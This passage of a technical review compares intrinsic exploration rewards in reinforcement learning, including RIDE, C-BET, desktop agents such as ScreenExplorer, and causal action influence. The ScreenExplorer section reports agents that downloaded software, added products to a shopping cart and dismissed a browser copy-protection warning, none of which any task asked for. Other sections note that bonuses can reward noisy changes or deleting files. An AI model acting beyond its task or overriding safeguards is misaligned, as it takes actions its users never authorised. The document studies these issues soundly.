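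RIDE's score on KeyCorridorS4R3 is also uncertain. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) reports that RIDE averaged 0.19 on the same task over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.37, which is what one success and four failures would give. RND averaged 0.23. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also co-wrote that paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the low score. RIDE's advantage is best supported in long rows of rooms joined by unlocked doors.

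### Mazes that stay the same

RIDE's advantage shrinks when the layout doesn't change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained the same agents on one fixed copy of ObstructedMaze2Dlh, and Count, RND and even plain IMPALA solved it.

They saw the same pattern after removing the extrinsic reward, so that no agent could benefit from stumbling on the goal early. Each agent trained for 50 million frames on ten rooms, with 200 steps per episode. These were the furthest rooms that the agents reached:

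| Bonus | Fixed maze | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Count | 9th | 4th |
| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

In the fixed maze, an agent acting at random explored the first room and never reached the second. Agents trained with any of the four bonuses did far better, so all four produce useful exploration when the agent can learn one layout. Only RIDE's exploration carried over fully to layouts the agent had not seen.

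New colours alone evidently don't make the Count bonus fail, at least in a task with seven small rooms. Raileanu and Rocktäschel changed the colours of the walls and the goal in every episode of such a task, trained the agents on four colours and tested them on two others. The best Count agent scored 0.77, the same as the best RIDE agent. The best RND agent scored 0.76 and the best ICM agent 0.73, though only one of the five ICM agents had learned the training task properly. These results fit poorly with the usual explanation, which is that novelty bonuses treat irrelevant differences, such as wall colours, as new.

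RIDE only matched the best of the other methods in two other games, both with fixed levels. On the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, every method did about equally well after a million frames, including IMPALA with no bonus, so the level is too easy to separate them, though adding the ICM bonus to the extrinsic reward made learning slower and the final result worse. In a nine-room maze from *Doom*, where the goal is 270 steps from the start, RIDE did as well as ICM, which rewards prediction errors, and the other methods failed.

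### A ball that changes colour

Raileanu and Rocktäschel also added a noisy TV to the seven-room task, in the form of a ball that switched to a random colour whenever the agent took one particular action. RIDE still learned the task. ICM did worse because its agent stayed near the ball to collect prediction errors, and Count needed more training, probably because each colour made familiar places look new.

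RIDE argues that random changes earn no reward because nothing trains the embedding to represent things the agent cannot influence. This doesn't quite fit the paper's test, in which the agent's own action triggered the colour change. Seeing a new colour therefore helps the inverse model identify that action. If the action has no other visible effect, the training loss encourages the embedding to represent the colour.

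The episodic count may explain the result better. MiniGrid has only six colours, so from any one position the ball can produce at most six different views. After that, states repeat and the bonus shrinks each time. A screen showing thousands of different pictures would be a harder test, because each picture would count as a first visit. If the embedding registered the pictures, RIDE would give the full bonus for each one.

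### Which actions earn the bonus

To see what RIDE rewards, Raileanu and Rocktäschel averaged the bonus for each type of action over 100 episodes in a maze of seven small rooms. All three agents had already learned this task:

| Bonus | Open a door | Move forward | Turn left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

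RIDE gave 2.7 times as much intrinsic reward for opening a door as for a step forward, and almost seven times as much as for a turn. RND and ICM each gave nearly the same reward for every action. A good part of the RIDE agent's intrinsic reward still came from walking. Opening all six doors gave a total of about 0.29, as much as 16 steps forward.

The 12-room maze gave a similar result, with 0.0116 for opening a door and 0.0032 for moving forward. ICM paid 0.0082 and 0.0086.

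In ObstructedMaze2Dlh, which has more kinds of objects to handle, RIDE's rewards varied much less between actions. It gave 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or the ball, and 0.0003 for other actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel describe this as a significant reward for handling objects, but the reward for opening a door was only about 1.7 times that for other actions. Because these figures are published to one significant digit, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2. RND's ratio was 1.4 (0.0034 against 0.0025). So RIDE's much larger reward for opening doors in MultiRoom does not extend to handling objects in general, and in this maze the relative sizes of its rewards are hard to distinguish from RND's.

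### A moved object or a moved viewpoint

The distance in RIDE's formula covers every change in the observation that the embedding represents, including changes caused by the agent's own movement. When the agent opens a door in MiniGrid, the door itself changes only one of the 147 numbers in the agent's view, the flag that marks it as open. The other changes come from tiles in the next room that were hidden until then. Opening a door onto a blank wall would change the world in the same way but change the view much less.

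Campero and colleagues tried giving RIDE a full map of the maze. On the map one action typically changes a single number, whether the agent has opened a door or done something trivial. They conclude that the bonus then becomes "largely uniform" and no longer picks out interesting states. They varied the view for the bonus and for the policy separately, with these scores for RIDE:

| View used for the bonus | View used for the policy | KeyCorridorS3R3 | ObstructedMaze1Dl | ObstructedMaze2Dlhb |
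|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Partial | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Full | Partial | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Partial | Full | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | Full | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

When the policy had a partial view, switching the bonus to the full map made little difference on the two easier tasks, but lowered the score on the hardest from 0.86 to 0.18. The full-map bonus evidently keeps some useful information but loses enough to matter when the task is long. This fits the idea that RIDE favors doors partly because they reveal new rooms.

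This can't be the whole explanation, because turning on the spot also replaces much of the agent's partial view, yet it received the least reward of the three actions in the seven-room maze. The learned embedding must give some changes more weight than others, which may also be why the version with raw observations failed.

RIDE's formula can reward an agent for changes in its viewpoint alone. *Focus on Impact* (Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues, 2022) used the formula as the only exploration reward for a simulated robot in 3D scans of real buildings. The robot couldn't move objects. It could only go forward 25 centimetres or turn 10 degrees, so its "impact" consisted entirely of changes in the camera image. Because camera images almost never repeat exactly, the paper replaced RIDE's exact visit count with an estimate. One version counted visits to squares on a grid, and another used a pseudo-count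 from a model of the images.

They compared each version with a reward that used the same estimate but set the distance to a constant 1. In their test set of large buildings, with 1,000 steps per episode, the averages over five seeds were:

| Estimate of the count | Reward | Area seen (m²) | Area mapped correctly (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | With distance | 212 | 174 |
| Image model | Count only | 172 | 140 |
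| Grid | With distance | 190 | 169 |
| Grid | Count only | 195 | 144 |

The distance term helped in three of the four comparisons, but with the grid it slightly reduced the area the robot saw. So a bonus for changing the view can make a robot explore better even if it changes nothing in the building. This is useful for mapping the rooms, but good exploration scores are therefore not evidence that a RIDE agent has learned to manipulate its surroundings.

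### Change that the agent only witnesses

RIDE's formula uses the distance between the embeddings of consecutive states, without comparing what happened with what would have happened under another action. If a door opens on a timer while the agent stands in front of it, the distance is the same as if the agent had opened the door.

Any check for causal influence in RIDE has to come from the embedding, which is supposed to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. The formula itself contains no such check. Descriptions of RIDE sometimes overlook this. For example, *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as steering the agent towards transitions that are "both novel and causally influenced by its decisions".

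But the embedding may also represent things the agent can't control, such as cars, in which case RIDE rewards the agent when a car drives past. The agent could earn more by standing beside a busy road than by moving a small object in a quiet room, as long as the cars keep producing states it has not yet seen in that episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognise that an agent can earn a large bonus by chasing moving obstacles in one MiniGrid task.

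### A bonus that does not fade

In the 12-room maze, the average Count, RND and ICM bonuses fell to very low values early in training. RIDE's bonus kept varying and was still higher than the others after 100 million frames. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this an advantage because an agent that has not yet found the goal still receives a signal. The higher average is weak evidence by itself because the scales are arbitrary, but the persistence follows from the formula, which contains no count over all of training.

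Zhang and colleagues see the same property as a flaw in bonuses based on the difference between states, and call it asymptotic inconsistency. Training maximises the extrinsic reward plus the bonus, so if the bonus never disappears, the final policy may not be the best one for the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that persistent intrinsic rewards may bias policies away from optimal solutions, and describes shrinking their weight over time as an option. Zhang and colleagues mention RIDE's division by visit counts as an earlier response. Its effect is limited because the counts restart in every episode, so they reduce the reward for opening the same door twice in one episode, but not for opening it once in each of a million episodes.

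RIDE's lasting bonus did little harm in the mazes that RIDE solved. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their BeBold bonus, which fades because it depends on visit counts over the whole of training. The RIDE and BeBold agents ended within 0.01 of each other on all three MultiRoom tasks and the two smaller KeyCorridor tasks. But in these tasks the agent has to open doors to reach the goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode, so the bonus and the extrinsic reward mostly favour the same behaviour.

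## Paying for rare changes and for changes on a computer screen

RIDE pays more for a change that moves the embedding further. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, pay more for a change that is rare, which requires no embedding. Their method, C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), uses the bonus

r_intrinsic = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where s′ is the state after the action and c is the change that led to it. N(s′) and N(c) are the numbers of times the agent has met that state and that change, including this time.

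Parisi and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid with a key and a door, where the observation represents the key as a 5 and the agent as a 10. A bonus based on the raw distance between observations was larger for walking than for picking up the key, because walking moves the larger number. A bonus based on state counts alone was highest in the corners. C-BET's bonus was highest for picking up the key.

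### Counting changes

To encode a change, the training code joins the agent's views to the north, east, south and west into a panorama. It then subtracts the panorama before the action from the one after it. The difference, c, is a list of 588 numbers in MiniGrid.

If the agent bumps into a wall or tries a locked door without a key, the panorama stays the same and c is all zeros. Turning on the spot also gives all zeros, because the panorama's four directions are fixed. All these actions therefore add to the same count, which rises quickly. N(s′) uses the ordinary forward view, so a turn can still lead to a new state.

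For example, suppose an agent has already taken hundreds of actions that changed nothing:

| Event | N(s′) | N(c) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps into a familiar wall | 120 | 480 | 0.0017 |
| Turns to face a new view | 1 | 480 | 0.0021 |
| Picks up a key for the second time | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The agent gets a bonus 120 times as large for picking up the key as for hitting the wall. It gets almost nothing for the new view, because the bonus is high only if N(s′) and N(c) are both low. If the formula were 1/N(s′) + 1/N(c), the agent would get 1.002 for the new view and only 0.83 for the key.

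Opening a door for the first time earns 0.5, the highest possible bonus. If the agent keeps opening and shutting it, both counts reach 50 by the fiftieth opening, and the bonus falls to 0.01. A vase can break only once per episode, so the count for breaking it rises much more slowly. Parisi and colleagues warn that an environment may contain dangerous states or harmful objects that would attract the agent during training.

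### Exploring before there is a task

C-BET agents first train on the bonus alone. If the counts only grew, the bonus would shrink towards zero and the agent would have nothing to learn from. RIDE avoids this by resetting its counts every episode, but that can distort exploration when the bonus is the only reward.

Parisi and colleagues show this in an example with four states. The agent starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can only alternate between B and C, and once in D it can't leave. Suppose each visit to a state gives a reward of 1/N, where N is the number of visits to that state so far in the episode. Four steps through B, C, B and C earn 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, while four steps in D earn about 2.1. Because the counts start afresh, the agent faces the same choice in every episode, so the best policy never visits D.

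C-BET instead resets each count with a probability of 0.001 at every step. Counts usually carry over from one episode to the next, so B and C lose value as the agent revisits them, and D becomes worth visiting.

Training on the bonus produces a network that gives each action a score, f_i. When the agent later receives a task, a second network learns scores f_e from the extrinsic reward, and the policy is

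π = softmax(f_e + f_i)

The scores f_i no longer change, and the agent no longer receives the bonus. It starts out inclined to cause rare changes, so f_e has to outweigh f_i wherever this tendency interferes with the task. In such cases, Parisi and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of f_i.

### What C-BET learned in MiniGrid

Parisi and colleagues trained agents on three MiniGrid environments and then moved them to ten, seven of which were new. Before any training on the tasks, the C-BET agents reached the goal at least sometimes in all ten. Agents with a count-based bonus succeeded mostly in environments similar to those they had trained in, and agents with RIDE, RND or ICM did little better than random. After training on the tasks, only C-BET solved ObstructedMaze2Dlhb, the hardest environment that any method solved.

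The comparison may understate RIDE's performance. No method learned to solve the 12-room maze, although RIDE had solved it in its own paper and in the BeBold rerun. Parisi and colleagues gave RIDE's bonus a weight of 0.1 everywhere, while Raileanu and Rocktäschel had selected 0.5 through a search for most of the larger mazes.

They also found that RIDE's bonus faded quickly during training, although it had persisted in the original experiments. They attribute this to the prediction models learning too easily, but RIDE's formula contains no prediction error. Another possibility is that the embedding shrank, since they weighted the forward loss 100 times as heavily as the inverse loss.

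Counting changes helped only in combination with counting states. Without training on the tasks, C-BET agents succeeded in 33.6% of episodes, averaged over the ten environments and three choices of training environments. With state counts alone the figure was 28.4%, and with change counts alone it was 18.2%. The agents divided their actions as follows:

| Bonus | Forward | Turn | Pick up, drop or toggle |
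|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | 51.5% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Changes only, panorama | 58.4% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Changes only, forward view | 24.7% | 69.9% | 5.1% |

With the forward view, the agent spent most of its time turning, because a turn is the only action that always changes something. Parisi and colleagues argue that with the panorama the agent learns not to turn, because turns soon earn little reward. The averages don't show this, since the agent with the panorama turned about as often as the C-BET agent and differed from it mainly by walking more and handling objects less.

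The C-BET paper also trained agents in the maze with the colour-changing ball that RIDE had used as a noisy TV. With the ball present, C-BET agents used the action that changes its colour 12.8% of the time, up from 6.0% without the ball, and their success rate in the ten environments fell from 11.4% to 9.8%. For agents with the count-based bonus, the ball raised the success rate from 9.7% to 17.9%. It also reduced their toggling, which they had mostly used to open and shut doors, from 29% of their actions to 7%.

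### Rewarding changes on a real desktop

Software testers used rewards for changing a computer interface before anyone applied them to language models. *On Introducing Automatic Test Case Generation in Practice* (2021) describes AutoBlackTest, a tool that learns to favour actions that change a program's interface a lot. ARES, the tool in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Testing of Android Apps* (2021), gives a negative reward if the new screen resembles the previous one and a large positive reward otherwise.

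In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on a real Linux desktop. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and writes a short statement of intent and an action, such as a double-click at certain coordinates. An episode lasts ten steps, and eight desktops run in parallel. The prompt asks the model to explore as much as possible, and the model gets no extrinsic reward for completing a task.

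The main bonuses use cosine similarity, written sim, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

- The instantaneous change reward is 1 − sim(o, o′), where o and o′ represent the screen before and after the action.
- The subsequent change reward is the average of 1 − sim over all pairs made of one screen from before the step and one from after it.
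- The curiosity reward is 1 − sim(o′, ô), where ô is the screen that a separate network, the world model, predicted.

The code computes each of these twice, once from the image and once from the text on the screen. It adds the six results to two smaller terms, which reward a statement of intent that matches that text. It then multiplies the sum by 1 if the action has a valid format and by 0 otherwise.

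The learning algorithm compares the reward for each action with the average over all 80 actions in the batch. It credits each action only with its own reward, so opening a browser would get no credit for the pages the agent visits afterwards. The subsequent change reward partly makes up for this, because it is higher when the later screens differ from the earlier ones.

RIDE divides its change reward by a visit count, but Niu and colleagues do not. Suppose an agent switches back and forth between two screens whose images have a similarity of 0.4. Every switch earns an instantaneous reward of 0.6. The subsequent reward is about 0.3, because about half of the pairs consist of the same screen twice. If the agent instead visited a new screen at every step, all with a similarity of 0.4 to one another, both rewards would be 0.6. The loop therefore earns about 0.9 from the two terms, three quarters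 of the 1.2 earned by visiting new screens. The curiosity reward for the loop would also fall once the world model had learned to predict both screens.

### How much the training helped

Niu and colleagues measured diversity as the difference between screens, both within an episode and across 20 episodes, and averaged the results for images and text. They tested the models at temperature 1.0, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, except for OpenAI Computer Use, which ran at its default:

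| Model | Actions in a valid format | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 62% | 0.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 0.51 |
| After distillation | 93% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 96% | 0.43 |
| doubao-1.5-ui-tars | 82% | 0.45 |
| OpenAI Computer Use | 95% | 0.35 |

Distillation here means fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on selected actions from the reinforcement learning run. The selected actions had to have a clearly stated intent and carry it out.

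Training made the small model much better at exploring this desktop. By episode 50 it was opening applications, and by episode 100 it was reading news articles and trying out LibreOffice. But the reward encouraged nearly the same thing that the diversity score measures, and the other models had no training on this desktop. The trained models' lead also comes from variety within each episode. Across episodes, doubao-1.5-ui-tars had the most varied images, at 0.76 against 0.68 for both trained versions. Niu and colleagues did not test whether the exploration made the model better at tasks.

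The change rewards were not enough alone. When Niu and colleagues removed the world-model reward, training stalled early and the agent struggled even to produce valid actions. They attribute this to a narrower spread of rewards within each batch, which made it harder for the algorithm to distinguish better actions from worse ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also failed to improve without the world-model reward. Removing the instantaneous change reward did less damage, but the agent often got stuck repeating ineffective actions after opening the browser.

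### A menu and a deleted file can earn the same

Some agents got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites. Niu and colleagues recognise this as the noisy TV problem. When a video is playing, the screenshot will be different a second later whatever the agent does, so even an action with no effect can earn the change reward.

The reward also doesn't measure how serious a change is. If opening a menu and deleting a file each lower the image similarity to 0.95, both earn an instantaneous image reward of 0.05. One key press closes the menu, but the deletion may be permanent. An action with large effects elsewhere, such as sending an email, may barely change the screen.

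Niu and colleagues measure similarity only from screenshots and the text in them. They write that operating system information, such as which processes are running, would also be suitable, but using it would take considerable engineering.

Their agents did things that were not part of any assigned task. The 7-billion-parameter model downloaded software and put products in a shopping cart. The smaller one dismissed a browser warning about copy protection to watch a video.

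### New code, new screens and repeated screens

Change rewards are still unusual for agents that operate computers. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, sorts their rewards into fixed rules, learned reward models and judgements by language models. But several projects from 2026 reward exploration of an interface, and most use a more selective measure than the difference between two screenshots.

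In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) give the agent a reward of 1 if its action makes a web application run code that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. A video that keeps playing mostly runs the same code, so it should soon stop producing rewards. The agent could get a reward the first time it deletes a file, but probably not for deleting a second one in the same way.

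The researchers had a language model explore 86 applications and used the rewards to select 24,000 examples for fine-tuning a smaller model. In ten new applications, the smaller model earned a reward on an average of 20.7 out of 50 steps. Two other open models averaged 8.4 and 5.9, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 20.9 with screenshots.

In *ScreenSearch*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) reward new screens and new transitions between screens on Windows desktops. They warn that novelty alone can "over-reward superficial visual change", so their system treats near-identical screens as one. It also rewards moving to screens where actions have more predictable results. The rewards guide the choice of the next action directly and do not train a policy. Every run starts from a clean copy of the virtual machine, so files the agent deletes are restored for the next run.

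In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalise the agent for repeating an observation within an episode instead of rewarding it for new ones. They argue that rewarding novelty directly can draw an agent into varied but irrelevant behaviour. The penalty term can total at most zero, so the agent can't gain from it by putting off the goal. In text-based household tasks and a simulated web shop, their method raised success rates and reduced invalid and repeated actions. An agent that deleted a file would still avoid the penalty if the deletion produced a new message.

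In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a list of checkpoints for each environment, such as places the agent can reach and objects it can use. The reward is the fraction of the list that the agent discovers, so changes outside the list earn nothing. The method requires a suitable list for every training environment. They alternated this training with training on tasks, which improved later task performance.

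*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found a weaker benefit. A curiosity-driven agent explored Game Boy games, and a vision-language model turned the agent's experience into written advice for each game. With the advice, average task completion rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Completion rose from 72% to 88% in one Bomberman game but fell by more than a fifth in two detective games.

### Comparing screens to check an action

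Some systems compare the screen before and after an action without rewarding the agent for the difference. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains a separate network that takes both screenshots, the action and the task instruction. The network estimates whether the action succeeded, how far the action advanced the task and what kind of error occurred, if any. The agent gets no further training. If the estimated chance of success is low, the agent can try again or go back.

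Under VisCritic, a large change can count against an action. In Qian's example, an agent means to click "Order" but hits "Share", and a window pops up. A bonus based only on change would reward the pop-up, while VisCritic should classify the action as a click on the wrong target. An action that changes nothing usually counts as a failure under both methods.

With VisCritic, the average score of an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 27.2% to 32.6% across four interactive benchmarks. A version that compared raw pixels was less accurate at judging whether actions had succeeded, with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 70.5%, against 84.6% for the learned comparison. Animations, advertisements and slow-loading content can still mislead VisCritic, and it can miss small changes such as a counter going from 3 to 4.

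## Paying for causal influence over objects

A change bonus can reward an agent for changes it did not cause, such as a door opening on a timer. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) introduced an influence bonus that avoids this by comparing the likely effects of different actions. Its measure, causal action influence (CAI), is how much information the agent's choice of action carries about a particular object's next state.

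### Objects within reach

The method starts from a state that is already divided into entities, S = S_1 × … × S_N. For a robot arm at a table, one part might hold the gripper's position and speed, and another the position of a block.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it can affect one step later. A graph for a whole episode needs almost every possible arrow, because the gripper might touch the block at some point. But the gripper is usually too far away to affect the block. Seitzer and colleagues therefore use a local causal graph, which keeps only the arrows that are active in the current state s.

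CAI measures the strength of the arrow from the action A to the object's next state S′_j. The arrow is present in state s exactly when S′_j depends statistically on A in that state. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if this dependence appears under any policy, it appears under every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The training code can therefore measure influence with uniformly random actions, even if the agent chooses its actions differently.

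### Influence in bits

The definition is

C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s) = average over actions a of D_KL( p(s′_j | s, a) ‖ p(s′_j | s) )

Here, I is mutual information, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The first distribution is the prediction for the object when the action is known, and the second is the prediction when the action is unknown.

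Suppose the agent has four equally likely actions and their effects on a block are certain:

| Effect of the four actions | Divergence for each action (bits) | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None reaches the block | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One moves it, three leave it where it is | 2, 0.42, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Each moves it to a different place | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the block has a 1/4 chance of moving if the action is unknown. Learning that the agent took the action that moves it raises this chance to 1, which gives log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. Learning that the agent took one of the other three actions raises the chance of the block staying put from 3/4 to 1, which gives log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. The average over the four actions is 0.81 bits.

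The same quantity equals H(S′_j | s) − H(S′_j | A, s), where H is entropy. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the action that moves the block worked only half the time, influence would fall from 0.81 to 0.29 bits. If the block jittered at random regardless of what the agent did, influence would be zero.

An agent therefore gets no bonus for watching a television that shows static. But if the television has a remote control and one of the agent's four actions switches to a random new picture, the influence is 0.81 bits, the same as for a switch that turns on a lamp. The randomness doesn't increase the bonus, but the bonus doesn't fade with repetition either.

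### Estimating influence with a learned model

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so the training code fits a neural network to its experience. Given a state and an action, the network predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, for the object's next position. To score a state, the code then draws K actions at random, predicts the outcome of each, and computes

Ĉ_j(s) = (1/K) Σ_i D_KL( p(s′_j | s, a⁽ⁱ⁾) ‖ (1/K) Σ_k p(s′_j | s, a⁽ᵏ⁾) )

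The second distribution is the mixture of all K predictions. The score is close to zero when the predictions are nearly identical, because each one then matches the mixture, and high when they are far apart. The agent doesn't have to try the K actions, because the network predicts their effects.

The divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, so Seitzer and colleagues average two approximations and replace any negative result with zero. They used 64 sampled actions when testing the measure and 32 when training agents.

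Sampling can miss influence that only a few actions have. If one random action in 64 would touch the block, a sample of 32 contains no such action about 60% of the time, and the score is then zero even with a perfect model. In tests, changing the sample size K made little difference to overall accuracy, but Seitzer and colleagues think a larger sample matters in borderline cases.

### Changing an object and being able to change it

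The formula C_j(s) contains the state but not the action the agent took, because Seitzer and colleagues define a cause by the "but-for" test. Under this test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action.

Their example is a robot arm that is close to an object and moves away, leaving the object where it is. Under the but-for test, moving away still counts as a cause of the object's position, because another action would have pushed the object somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to every action available in that state, so the test can show whether the agent had influence but not which actions made a difference.

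In that state, the agent gets the same bonus whether it pushes the object or moves away. But moving away puts the object out of reach, and the bonus is then zero, so training favours getting close to the object and staying there.

An ideal change bonus based only on a cup's state would reward different situations from CAI:

| Situation | The cup changes | The agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper pushes the cup | Yes | Yes |
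| The gripper surrounds the cup but does not move it | No | Yes |
| The cup rolls away, out of reach | Yes | No |
| The cup stands on a distant shelf | No | No |

An agent could collect an influence bonus indefinitely by keeping its gripper around a vase without moving the vase. Breaking the vase would end the bonus if the pieces landed out of reach. A change bonus would reward the agent for breaking the vase but not for waiting.

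An influence bonus still often leads the agent to change its environment, because some states give it more influence than others and it may have to move objects to reach them. A block on a table moves only if the gripper pushes it, but once the gripper holds the block, nearly every motion of the arm moves it. In one of the training runs that Seitzer and colleagues analysed, the scores were highest after the agent had learned to lift the block.

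### Tests of the measure itself

Before using CAI as a reward, Seitzer and colleagues tested how well it identifies states where the agent has influence. In 1DSlide, an agent on a line has to hit a block so that it slides to a target. In FetchPickAndPlace, a simulated arm with seven joints picks up a block. To get the correct labels, they simulated the strongest push in each direction for 1DSlide and estimated how far the gripper could move in one step for FetchPickAndPlace.

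| Score | 1DSlide: average precision | 1DSlide: best F1 | Arm: average precision | Arm: best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Contact | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Average precision is 1 if every state with influence scores higher than every state without it. The contact baseline uses the simulator's record of when the agent touches the block, so it misses states where the agent could have touched the block but did not. The attention baseline uses the internal weights of a transformer trained to predict the block's position.

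The entropy baseline is weaker than its name suggests. It is supposed to measure all the uncertainty about the block's next position, but the code averages the uncertainty that remains once each action is known. That leaves out the differences between actions that CAI measures.

CAI detected influence less well on data from an arm moving at random. The arm had influence in only 3.3% of those steps, compared with 45.3% in the main test. In one episode the arm touched the block briefly and then hovered beside it for several steps. According to the labels, the arm could still have moved the block, but the CAI score was low. An untrained agent's encounters with the block are mostly this brief, so the bonus is probably least reliable early in training.

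### Training a robot arm

Seitzer and colleagues first trained the arm with CAI as its only reward. After 2,000 episodes of 50 steps, the arm had learned to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air.

The arm then had to move the block to a target, with a reward of 0 at the target and −1 at every other step. The learning algorithm already included hindsight experience replay, a strong method for such tasks, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the block ended up as if it had been the target. With a well-chosen bonus weight ω, the agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without the bonus.

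When the weight ω was too high, the bonus dominated the task. Seitzer and colleagues capped the score at 2 and the total reward at 0, so that no state could give more reward than the target. With ω = 0.2, the highest bonus is 0.4, and a step away from the target earns at most −0.6. With ω = 0.5, the highest bonus is 1, so holding the block somewhere else could earn as much as delivering it. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training did not improve the results.

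They also used the measure to choose actions. The agent took an exploratory action 30% of the time, normally chosen at random. The modified version instead chose the sampled action whose predicted outcome differed most from the mixture. In the four-action example, that would be the one action that moves the block, which has a divergence of 2 bits. Unlike the bonus, this rule distinguishes between pushing the block and moving away from it. It roughly halved the experience the agent needed, and combining it with the bonus helped further.

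The combination learned faster than VIME, which rewards information gained about how the environment works. Ensemble disagreement, which rewards the agent when the predictions of several learned models differ, came closer to matching the combination. Seitzer and colleagues call it a viable alternative. Its best version measured disagreement only about the block's position, so some of CAI's advantage over general exploration bonuses may come from focusing on the right object.

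The most effective single use of CAI was to select episodes for training, rather than to reward the agent. Off-policy algorithms store past episodes and train on them repeatedly, and Seitzer and colleagues selected those with high influence more often. Together with the bonus and the choice of actions, this brought the arm to 95% success within 3,000 episodes. Selecting episodes this way also worked when the table rotated and carried the block with it, so the model could apparently separate the arm's influence from the table's.

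### Pushing boxes with a legged robot

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the bonus to train a four-legged robot to push objects with its body. A high-level policy chooses the robot's velocity every 0.2 seconds, and a low-level policy controls the joints every 0.02 seconds to move the robot at that velocity. Only the high-level policy trains on the CAI bonus.

The high-level reward has three terms: a sparse reward when the object is at its target, the CAI bonus, and a small penalty for abrupt changes in the requested velocity. The weight on the bonus is 40 for scores up to 0.00012 and increases for higher scores. A score of 0.00012 gives a bonus of about 0.005, while 0.00027 gives about 0.038, nearly eight times as much. The sparse reward is 15 in the simplest task and 40 in the others.

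Learning an accurate model of pushing takes a lot of data if the robot starts from scratch, so Yuan and colleagues start with a simple rule. The rule assumes that the box moves directly away from the robot at the speed of approach if the robot is close to the box and moving towards it, and that the box otherwise stays still. A neural network then learns to correct the rule for effects such as friction and collisions with walls. To measure influence, the code samples 64 velocities close to the robot's current one, because the robot can't reach an arbitrary velocity within 0.2 seconds.

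Yuan and colleagues tested CAIMAN on three main tasks in simulation: pushing a box to a target, around a wall, and past several walls. They compared it with a reward for being close to the box and with two versions of random network distillation (RND), one that rewarded novelty anywhere in the state and one that rewarded only novelty in the state of the box. They trained each method with three random seeds and measured success over 800 episodes.

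Without walls, most methods had some success. With walls, only CAIMAN and box-only RND did well, and CAIMAN's final success rates were higher. Full-state RND failed at all three tasks. As with ensemble disagreement on the robot arm, the novelty bonus was much more useful when restricted to the right object.

CAI failed in the tasks with walls when its model used only the simple rule or only a learned network. When Yuan and colleagues moved the target to random places in front of a wall, an agent that started with the corrections learned in the earlier wall task trained much faster than one that learned them from scratch.

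The robot also learned to push a cart with two ordinary wheels and two swivelling ones. CAIMAN succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly matching the best of the other methods. Yuan and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on a real Unitree Go2 robot, which pushed a 5.5-kilogram box to its target and around an obstacle without further training. An external motion-capture system tracked the positions of the robot, the box and the obstacles.

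### Relation to empowerment

CAI is closely related to empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. For a single step from state s, the two formulas are:

- Empowerment: E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′ ; A | S = s)
- Causal action influence: C_j(s) = I(S′_j ; A | S = s), with all actions equally likely

Empowerment uses whichever action probabilities give the most information, while CAI fixes them in advance. When one action in four moves a block and effects are certain, CAI is 0.81 bits. Empowerment over the block is 1 bit, which an agent reaches by choosing the block-moving action half the time. If only one action in 64 moved the block, CAI would fall to 0.12 bits, but empowerment would still be 1 bit. CAI never exceeds one-step empowerment, and it is easier to compute because it doesn't require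 searching for the best probabilities.

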